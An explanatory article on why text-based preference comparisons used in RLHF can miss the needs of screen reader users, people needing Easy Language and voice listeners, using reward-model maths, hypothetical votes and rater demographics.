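# Accessibility needs of disabled users that text-based preference comparisons miss

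## Background: preference comparisons and the ways disabled users receive an answer

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly with preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model towards the kind of answer people pick. They use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, length and layout. The people who compare the answers, called raters, usually read them on a screen. Many users receive answers differently. Some hear them through software that speaks the contents of the screen, some can read but struggle with long sentences or unfamiliar words, and some talk to the model and listen to its reply because typing is hard for them. These users may need things from an answer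 that a choice between two texts on a screen does not record.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. To show how much format can vary, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints two answers to the question of how to improve one's sleep. One, of the kind an early language model gave, is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other resembles what current models write. It has a title, a numbered list under "Tonight (quick wins)", a bulleted list under "Daily basics (most impact)", arrows that link each habit to its effect, and a closing rule made of three phrases joined by plus signs. Below, A refers to the short answer and B to the formatted one.

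Suppose one model produced both. A language model writes piece by piece and picks each piece partly by chance, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. The developer's software shows A and B on a page, and a rater clicks on one. The page varies by developer. Lambert describes an early interface from Anthropic in which a paid rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies, and a version of ChatGPT that occasionally showed ordinary users two replies and asked which they preferred. Arena, a public site for comparing models, also lets people declare a tie. Some interfaces ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually discard this rating before training and keep only which answer won. Meta used the rating to train its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

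Only a preference label remains after the comparison. In the standard notation, set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a label consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The textbook also warns against treating labels as ground truth, since raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, so it can still be incorrect. If the rater in the example chooses B, the record contains the question about sleep, the text of both answers and the choice of B.

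A pile of such records cannot train a chat model by reinforcement learning directly, because that method needs a score for every new answer the model tries. So developers first train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

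The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A leads by 1 point, it is about 0.73, and if A leads by 3 points, it is about 0.95.

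The formula looks less arbitrary in its older form. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let A win with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), as if each answer held p tickets in a raffle. Writing each strength as e^r and simplifying gives the version with σ. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to another score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

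To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a score, r, at the end of the text. They then train the model to reduce a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels. In the sleep example, where B won, equal scores give a penalty of 0.69. A 2-point lead for B lowers the penalty to 0.13, while a 2-point lead for A raises it to 2.13. Over many labels, the model learns to give higher scores to answers with the features that winning answers tend to share. It receives each answer as text, including formatting symbols, but doesn't receive the page the rater looked at or any sound.

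In the last step, the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it began. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this sequence at OpenAI with labels from about 40 contractors, who ranked several answers at a time. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves.

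*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the chat model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training.

Much has changed around this recipe since 2022. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert places preference training between a stage that teaches the model to answer questions and a newer stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Other AI models now supply many of the labels. The leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels they use. Preference training still shapes style in particular, and layout and wording determine whether someone who cannot see or follow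 B can use it.

### From text to page, speech or braille

A chat model outputs plain text, so the headings and bullets in B begin as markdown, a convention in which ordinary keyboard symbols stand for formatting. A number sign at the start of a line marks a heading, a hyphen marks a list item, a pair of asterisks on each side of a phrase makes it bold, and vertical bars separate the cells of a table. The chat application then renders the text, converting these symbols into the formatting the user receives. On a web page, a line marked as a heading should appear in larger type and carry a hidden tag that identifies it as a heading to other software. An application can produce the visible formatting but omit the hidden tags, or it can skip rendering and leave the raw symbols in the text.

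The hidden tags matter because of screen readers. University of Michigan-Flint's *How Screen Readers Work* defines a screen reader as a program that reads the text on the screen aloud through a speech synthesizer or sends it to a braille display, a device whose pins rise and fall to form braille characters. A screen reader can read a page from top to bottom, but WebAIM, an organization that works on web accessibility, explains that a user can also go line by line, jump from link to link, or move by headings if the page has any. In JAWS and NVDA, the two most common Windows screen readers, the H key jumps to the next heading and another command lists all the headings, according to a guide from Illinois DoIT, the state's technology department. At a table, the program announces the number of columns and rows, and further commands move from cell to cell. These commands let users survey a page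 and find what they need, as sighted readers do by glancing at it. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 67.8% of respondents said they would likely start by moving through the headings when looking for information on a long page. The sample was not controlled, so the figure may not hold for all screen reader users. Only 8.2% of the 1,780 respondents left blank a list of ways they might use AI online, which included describing images and summarizing documents.

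Text-to-speech (TTS) reads text aloud but lacks a screen reader's full set of navigation commands. The University of Arizona lists people with dyslexia and learning disabilities among those who use it. Voice assistants also use TTS. Someone listening to a smart speaker has no page to navigate and hears the answer once, in order, at the speed of the voice.

Rendering can change how the words in B reach a user, but it doesn't change the words themselves, which are the obstacle for some readers. Two kinds of simplified writing address this. Plain language is for the general public. It uses common words and the active voice, and avoids jargon. Easy Language, also known as Easy-to-Read, is stricter and mainly serves people with intellectual disabilities. Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego (2025) compare the two in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025*. They note that Easy-to-Read texts follow formal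 guidelines and use short, simple sentences that may each be on a separate line, and that members of the target group generally test the texts before publication.

Answer B advises morning light because it "helps set circadian rhythm". A plain language version might read, "Get five to ten minutes of daylight each morning. It helps your body know when to sleep." An Easy Language writer would probably shorten this to something like "Go outside every morning. Daylight helps you sleep at night", with each sentence on its own line. The writer would then ask readers with intellectual disabilities whether it made sense to them, because an untested version is only a guess at Easy Language.

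### Three users, one answer

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes *Stories of Web Users*, a collection of short portraits of disabled people using technology. Suppose that three of these people each ask a chat model about sleep and receive answer B.

Lakshmi, a senior accountant who is blind, uses a screen reader on her computer and phone. B could suit her well because, if "Tonight" and "Daily basics" are tagged as headings, she can skip the section she doesn't want and return to a single item without hearing everything again. If the application has only made those lines bold, they look much the same to a sighted person, but the H key, which jumps between headings, skips them. The arrows and plus signs are a smaller problem. Depending on her settings, the screen reader may speak their names or drop them, and if it drops them, she loses the link between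 a habit and its effect. Above all, she needs real structure and an answer that doesn't depend on sight to make sense.

In W3C's *Sophie, basketball fan with Down syndrome*, short sentences and simple words help Sophie, abbreviations slow her down, and a page full of text overwhelms her. She likes headings because they let her take in a page in small pieces, so she might keep B's layout but change nearly all its wording. "Circadian rhythm" is jargon, and the advice to make the bedroom so boring that "your brain gives up" is a joke she would have to work out. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) name complex sentences, specialist vocabulary, implicit metaphors and densely packed information as typical barriers for people with intellectual disabilities. Sophie needs fewer ideas at a time, in words she already knows, and an explanation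 of any hard word that has no simpler substitute.

W3C's *Ade, reporter with limited use of his arms* describes a reporter with a spinal cord injury. Using a keyboard for long tires him, so he dictates longer pieces with speech recognition software. Suppose that he also uses a chat model's voice mode and listens to the reply. Listeners hear speech in sequence and can't look back at it, as Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) point out in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, and bullet points and parentheses have no natural spoken form. B is full of such formatting. Its "(fan/eye mask)" and its final string of phrases joined by plus signs would be hard to follow by ear, and by the sixth tip Ade may have forgotten the first. He needs a short reply in whole sentences, with the most useful advice first and an easy way to ask for more by voice. He can see, so B might suit him at other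 times, when he is looking at a screen and doesn't need to type.

W3C cautions that other people with the same disabilities may have different experiences, so none of the three stands for a whole group. But their examples do show that an answer's accessibility depends on who is using it. The headings in B help Lakshmi and Sophie but don't help Ade while he listens. The short answer A would probably please Ade, but it gives Lakshmi less detail than she could comfortably navigate.

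### The claim in three parts

The claim that text-based comparisons miss these needs bundles together three claims, which could be true or false separately.

A preference label records that a rater chose response B over response A, but not why. A screen reader user who chose B because she could move through it by heading would leave the same record as a sighted rater who chose it for its extra tips.

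If few raters are blind, have an intellectual disability or depend on speech, then few of them encounter the problems that Lakshmi, Sophie and Ade do, and their choices reflect other concerns. How much this affects the comparisons depends on who the raters are and how well people without a disability can judge on behalf of those who have one.

Raters judge a rendered answer in only one form, usually a visual one. On a screen, a working heading can look the same as a line of bold text, and raters don't have to hear an arrow read aloud. Even Ade, rating on a screen, might choose B and then regret it the next time he listened to such an answer.

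Each fault needs a different repair. Recruiting disabled raters changes who chooses, but those raters may still see the wrong display, and their choices may still be recorded without reasons. Playing the answers aloud to existing raters changes the display but not who chooses. Asking raters for their reasons changes the record, but raters can only mention problems they noticed. Even if all three claims hold, some needs may be met by luck. For example, sighted raters may reward headings because they look tidy, and Lakshmi then gets headings she can use.

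## What a comparison leaves out even when every rater answers well

Even if every rater considers both answers carefully and picks the one that serves them better, their labels can miss an access need for any of four reasons. The two answers may not differ in the feature that somebody needs. The label doesn't record who chose, or whether that person read the answers or heard them. It also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. Finally, a rater who can use neither answer still has to pick one.

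### No contrast between the answers

Imagine a simple reward model that scores an answer by adding up its features, such as whether it has headings and how many hard words it contains, each multiplied by a weight. Training has to work out the weights from the labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, studied which pairs of answers are worth paying raters to compare. They used Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how much a set of labels can reveal about a weight. For a single feature, each comparison contributes

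p(1 − p)(Δφ)²

Here φ (phi) is the amount of the feature in an answer, Δφ is the difference in φ between the two answers, and p is the probability that a rater chooses the first one. The contributions add up over comparisons, and the standard error of the estimated weight (its typical margin of error) is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

Let φ be 1 for an answer with headings and 0 for an answer without, and suppose for now that two answers differ in nothing else. If only one has headings, Δφ is 1. If raters choose that one 60% of the time, each label contributes 0.24, and 1,000 labels contribute 240, for a standard error of about 0.065. If both answers have headings, Δφ is 0, and the labels contribute nothing however many raters vote. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes the extreme case, in which comparing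 two identical alternatives yields no information. The other factor, p(1 − p), is largest when raters split evenly and shrinks when one answer is almost certain to win. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

Real pairs differ in several features at once. For the two sleep answers, A and B, these are length, wording, headings and symbols. The formula then becomes a matrix, and if headings and length always increase together, the labels can determine only their combined weight. A reward model could then learn to favor answers like B without separating the effect of the headings from that of the extra tips, and it might score a long answer with no headings nearly as high. That would be bad for Lakshmi, who needs headings to navigate. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a related gap, which is that scores are comparable only between answers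 or features connected by similar comparisons. If raters compare Easy Language answers only with each other, and standard answers only with each other, their labels can't show how much they prefer one kind to the other.

For Sophie, the most likely problem is that a chat model writes at much the same reading level every time. Then neither answer is easy to read, and she can't vote for an easier one. The labels give no signal about hard words, so the model probably keeps using them as often as before.

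Researchers at Meta measured this kind of sameness for values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between model-generated answers, which the researchers had picked by hand to span known differences in values. People's choices varied widely, but the answers of 21 language models to the same prompts did not, and in English those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model at random, as developers usually do, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Training methods that had failed to learn people's preferences from the usual sets, even with answers from 21 models, did much better with deliberately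 varied answers from one model. The study did not cover accessibility, but the same kind of request can be made for any feature. A developer could ask for four answers at different reading levels, but someone would first have to think of varying reading level.

A difference in the text also helps little if raters can't perceive it. Suppose one answer marks "Tonight" as a heading and the other only makes it bold. The symbols differ, so Δφ is 1, but sighted raters see little difference and choose more or less at random. With enough labels, the reward model learns a precise estimate that a real heading has no value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, comparison labels alone can't separate how much people value something from how much attention they paid to it. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would solve this.

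### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for any information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. This includes a rater's disability and how the answers were rendered for that rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, report that the datasets open to analysis typically hold the prompt, the answers, the label and often a timestamp, but that rater identifiers are unreliable and working conditions are usually missing. They hypothesize that stress shifts raters' labels, though they don't yet have evidence that it does. Their statistical argument also applies to rendering. Random influences tend to cancel out over many labels, but a condition that pushes most judgments the same way doesn't, and reading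 on a screen could be such a condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but low-income students miss information they need to pay for college.

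What does training do with conflicting votes like these? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. The Borda count of an answer is its average probability of winning against the other answers in the pool:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version. Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher average win rate must end up with the higher score.

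This differs from majority rule. Suppose raters compare A and B with a compromise, C, which has whole sentences under a few headings. 55% of raters rank them B, C, A, and the other 45%, who listen, rank them C, A, B. B beats each rival 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.55. C beats B 45% of the time and always beats A, so its count is 0.725, and A's is 0.225. C gets the top score although most raters prefer B to it. Halpern and colleagues say the rule generally favors a broadly acceptable answer over one that a narrower majority backs.

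That tendency could help disabled users, but only if there are enough of them. If listeners make up 4% of the raters, B's count rises to 0.96, C's falls to 0.52, and B wins. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this leads to a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Under that rule, the compromise loses even with 45% of raters against B, because B still wins both of its contests.

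Pooling does no harm when hidden context doesn't change the order of the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. A factual error about sleep hurts Lakshmi, Sophie and Ade as it hurts everyone else, so pooled votes against it serve them well. Pooling can do harm when a feature helps some people and hinders others, and raters do disagree about such features. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several raters per pair and found conflicting preferences in 39% of one and 24% of the other. In the samples of conflicts they read, format played a part in 20% and 32% respectively, and length in 38% and 44%.

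### A hypothetical vote with 4% listeners

All the numbers in this example are invented. The answers are again the formatted B and the short A. Of the raters, 96% read both on a screen and choose B with probability 0.60. The remaining 4% listen to both and choose B with probability 0.10. (A real figure for the listeners would have to come from experiments that compare reading with hearing.) The pooled rate for B is

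0.96 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.58

The Bradley-Terry model turns this rate into a gap between the two rewards, r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Without the listeners, the gap would have been 0.41.

Reinforcement learning then widens the split. It penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and the size of that penalty is usually written β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimum for this training. At that optimum, the odds of B over A are the odds before training multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the odds start even and β = 0.1, they become e^3.2, or roughly 25 to 1, and the model writes the formatted answer about 96% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of listeners.

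| Listeners among raters | Pooled rate for B | Reward gap | B after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 4% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 96% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.45 | −0.20 | 12% |

Listeners would have to be 20% of the raters just to produce a tie. The output also depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the trained model reproduces the vote, with 58% formatted answers. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, even a 51 to 49 split leads the model to give only the majority's answer. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". The starting point matters too. With β = 0.1, a model that already formats 80% of its answers would end at 99%. A model that started even would also end at 99% if the developer first took the majority vote of three raters on each pair, because that raises B's rate from 58%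 to about 62%.

These figures apply at the optimum. Developers may stop training before they reach it, which reduces the effect, though Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can't remove it.

### No record of strength

If the formatted answer were completely useless to the listeners, so that they never chose it, the pooled rate would fall from 0.58 to 0.576, and the share of formatted answers after training would fall from 96.2% to 95.5%. The rate can't fall further because each listener has only one vote per comparison, the same as a reader who finds the formatted answer slightly tidier.

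The Bradley-Terry model infers how strongly people prefer one answer to another from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry gives both improvements about the same weight. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to observe. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Choices alone don't provide enough information to decide, for instance, whether making one answer usable by ear is worth making two others slightly less tidy.

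Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters what they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who reported that each took 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. The amount was 6.34 for a pair in which the losing answer was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair in which both answers were accurate and the winner was a little more formal and informative. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The method would need care with access needs, because they suggest making raters comparable by dividing each rater's amounts by how much they typically vary. This would shrink the amounts of someone for whom most differences are large.

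In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable when comparisons leave out the strength of users' preferences. They treat the single reward model as the taste of a "mythical user", fitted to a crowd of real ones. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then for some populations no method can achieve more than about 40% of the best average. This figure is a worst case over all possible populations and doesn't estimate the loss in practice.

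### No way to reject both answers

Suppose Sophie compares two answers that both mention circadian rhythm in long sentences. She may pick the one with more headings, or click at random, and either way the software records the answer she chose as the winner. The reward model's scores are only relative, so no particular score separates usable answers from unusable ones. If every answer in the dataset were too hard for her, the model would still rank one of them first.

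Forced choices can hide that people would have rejected both answers. An even split might mean that every rater wavers, that half firmly want one answer and half the other, or that all of them would have rejected both or called a tie, and clicked at random because they had to choose. A developer should average out the noise in the first case, personalize the answers in the second, and ask people what they wanted in the third. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no test can distinguish such cases using only anonymous forced choices.

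Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of making them choose one. Three participants rated the answers to each prompt. A majority accepted at least two answers for 85 of the 107 prompts, and only one prompt had no answer that a majority accepted. Among these raters, then, a forced choice would usually have hidden the fact that a second answer was also acceptable. Prompts with no acceptable answer may be much more common among people who need Easy Language, but only their ratings could show whether they are.

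### Unmeasured needs and outvoted needs

Ade may get an answer he can't follow by ear for either of two reasons. The comparisons may never have measured his need, because the answers didn't differ in the relevant way, nobody who listens took part, or the display hid the difference. Or listeners may have voted against such answers but been outvoted when everyone's votes were pooled.

To measure a need that their existing data misses, developers have to collect new data, using more varied answers, other raters or another rendering of the answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats this as a budgeting question, in which a developer with limited money for human feedback decides which kinds of people to ask and which comparisons to show them.

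When a need is outvoted, collecting more labels from the same mix of people only gives a more precise estimate of the same pooled rate. Recruiting listeners may achieve little on its own. In the table above, raising their share of raters from zero to 4%, which might well be their true share of users, lowers the share of formatted answers only from 98% to 96%. The developer has to stop pooling the labels, either by telling the reward model whether the user will hear the answer or by using a reward method that takes groups into account.

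A developer can establish a small group's preference from few labels, provided the developer knows which labels came from that group. If 1,000 raters cast one vote each in the hypothetical example, 40 of the votes come from listeners. By the information formula, those votes contribute 40 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.6, which gives a standard error of about 0.5. The listeners' own reward gap is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. That is more than four standard errors below zero, so 40 labels are enough to establish that these listeners want the short answer.

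Without that knowledge the task is much harder. Gölz and colleagues see no hope of sorting users into groups when nothing identifies them and each may have made only one comparison. Linking labels from the same person would help. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of types in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Saravanan and colleagues propose showing a rater the same pair twice. If two different raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice, some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters. But in the hypothetical example, two random raters would disagree 48.7% of the time and a single rater 46.8%. It would take roughly 5,000 judgments of each kind to distinguish these rates with any confidence, and the test would not work if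 raters remembered the pair.

### What ties, ratings and written reasons recover

Developers can collect more than a bare choice from raters. Some interfaces already let raters mark a tie or show how strongly they prefer a response, and others could ask for a score or a reason.

A tie button recovers part of what a forced choice hides by letting raters say they have no preference. It doesn't show whether both answers were fine or both were useless, so raters need a separate button to reject both. A tie can also flag two answers that are too alike, but it doesn't provide a different answer to compare. Even when raters record ties, developers can lose them in training. In one of the datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, raters could declare ties, yet a reward model trained on the majority's labels still gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on pairs that most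 raters had called tied. Training on every individual label lowered this to 58%.

Separate ratings of each answer capture more than comparisons do. Raters can reject both answers by scoring both low, and the gap between the scores records some of how strongly they prefer one. Ratings may also restore some contrast, since formatting that is the same within a pair can vary from one prompt to the next. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to numerical ratings of benefit learns the average benefit of each answer despite hidden context, and that no method can always do this from comparisons.

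But an average still pools everyone's ratings, and a scale limits how strongly anyone can object. On a five-point scale, a listener can rate B at most 4 points below A. If listeners are 4% of the raters, they can bring B's average below A's only if readers prefer B by less than about a sixth of a point. Letting people express stronger feelings has its own risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that the format of the question also affects how raters behave and what the trained model does.

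Ratings leave out who the rater was, but they can suggest that it mattered. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two yes-or-no thresholds for each answer, which could be "usable" and "good". If people's ratings of an answer follow a bell curve, these thresholds can identify both the average and the spread, which comparisons alone can't. A developer could learn from a wide spread that an answer suits some people much better than others, but not which people.

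Written reasons are the best of the three at recovering hidden context. A rater can write "I was listening and lost track after the fourth tip", or expose a missing contrast by asking for something that neither answer offered. A reason can also roughly convey how strong a preference is. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave and found that many people separate what it should do by default from what it should do on request. A choice between two answers can't express this distinction, which Ade needs because he may want headings by default but none when he listens.

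Reasons are hard to use at scale. When two people coded the values in a sample of the descriptions, their agreement was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Even the word "accessibility" is ambiguous. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an earlier study of AI in education in which Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalization. A standard reward model also doesn't use the reasons, so they are wasted unless a developer finds another use for them.

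Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend combining ratings, comparisons and descriptions, and keeping each rater's labels together with information about the rater. Disability is sensitive information that some raters will prefer not to disclose. How an answer was presented is easier to record, because software that reads an answer aloud can log that it did so without asking the rater.

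## Who does the comparing, and how well they stand in for disabled users

In the hypothetical vote above, listeners made up 4% of the raters. Almost no public information exists about the real share for today's leading chat models. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. The information that is public comes mostly from older company papers and research datasets.

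### What is known about the raters

PRISM is one of the best documented datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analyzed these participants' written descriptions of ideal AI behavior. The PRISM paper lists ten demographic questions, on age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. The list doesn't include disability or assistive technology such as screen readers.

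PRISM may have had blind participants, but its published profiles don't show whether it did. Depending on the survey, 2.5% to 5.5% of people in the US have a vision disability. At those rates, PRISM would include roughly 40 to 80 people with one. Any who took part had little chance to choose answers with headings, because the researchers told the models to keep each answer to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

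Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, has more languages and more data per person. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The researchers balanced some subsets by age, gender and ethnicity, and matched their survey on education and region too. They didn't match on disability, though they may still have asked about it.

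Criticism of these datasets has mostly been about nationality and culture. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer preference dataset, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. Chua and colleagues chose their 20 Malaysian participants to cover the country's main ethnic groups and a wide range of ages. But a pool of raters could represent every country and ethnic group and still include nobody who uses a screen reader.

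Some developers have asked participants about disability. Google asked the volunteers who talked to its chatbot in *LaMDA* (2022). In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) put the question to crowdworkers doing red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. These crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's models also helped train reward models for harmlessness. *STAR* (2024), another red teaming project, reports the disabilities of both the people who attacked the models and those who judged the results.

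Judging whether disabled people are underrepresented among raters requires knowing their share of the population. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, cite an estimate that 61 million US adults, or about 26%, have a disability. For vision disabilities, BeAccessible's *Disability Statistics and Its Impact on Digital Accessibility* gives a Census Bureau figure of 2.5% of the civilian population and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figure of 5.5% of adults. Rechkemmer and Yin also surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks that has supplied many raters.

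| Group | Any disability | Vision difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US population | about 26% of adults | 2.5% (Census Bureau) or 5.5% of adults (CDC) |
| MTurk workers, Rechkemmer and Yin | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| Chatbot volunteers, *LaMDA* | 12% | no separate figure |
| Red team, Ganguli and colleagues | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Red team and judges, *STAR* | at most 54.3% | 12.5% |

The low figure for Ganguli and colleagues comes from only 115 people, one of whom reported difficulty seeing. At the Census Bureau's rate, a random group of that size would include about three such people, and it would include one or none about a fifth of the time. At the CDC's rate, it would include about six, and one or none would be very unlikely. So it isn't clear that people with vision difficulties were underrepresented by more than chance. Another 209 workers didn't answer the survey, and about 50 workers produced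 some 80% of the attacks. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell how much of the data came from the one person who reported difficulty seeing.

*STAR* has the opposite pattern. Its figure for vision is more than twice the CDC's, which may reflect better recruitment or a question that people understood more broadly. None of these figures measures how many people used a screen reader. *LaMDA* puts blindness in the same row as deafness, mental health difficulties and learning challenges, though these groups may want different things from an answer.

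A very small pool may also include no one with a given disability. About 40 contractors supplied the labels for the OpenAI model described earlier. If they were a random sample of a population in which 2.5% have a vision disability, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had one.

### How disabled raters drop out

Representing disabled raters may be harder than Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest, because these raters can drop out at several points between recruitment and the final dataset. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call finding more representative samples "a relatively straightforward problem to solve" compared with deciding what a model should be aligned to.

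Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and matched their UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. If Prolific had too few disabled people, this matching would not have corrected the shortage or revealed it.

The task page is the next obstacle. Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, ran an automatic checker on one page from each of 100 MTurk survey tasks. Only 2 pages met the most basic level of W3C's accessibility guidelines. On 95, the code didn't properly identify some controls, such as menus and buttons, to a screen reader. On 56, forms lacked a submit button, which can stop people who rely on a keyboard. The researchers also examined 12 transcription tasks by hand. One asked workers to transcribe audio, which a blind person could do, but gave all its instructions in an image with no text alternative.

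On a page for comparing answers, the same coding fault could leave a blind rater with two unnamed buttons and no way to tell which one selects answer A. The check is old, and it covered surveys, which are simpler than many rating pages. An automatic checker also can't show whether a persistent worker would have finished the survey despite the faults. The faults it finds are avoidable. Rechkemmer and Yin ran the same checker on their own surveys before posting them, and as far as they could tell, no respondent had trouble with access.

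In PRISM, people rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers hid the number so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. A screen reader normally speaks a slider's value as it moves, so unless the page handled this specially, a blind participant would either have heard the number that others couldn't see, or heard nothing and had to guess the slider's position.

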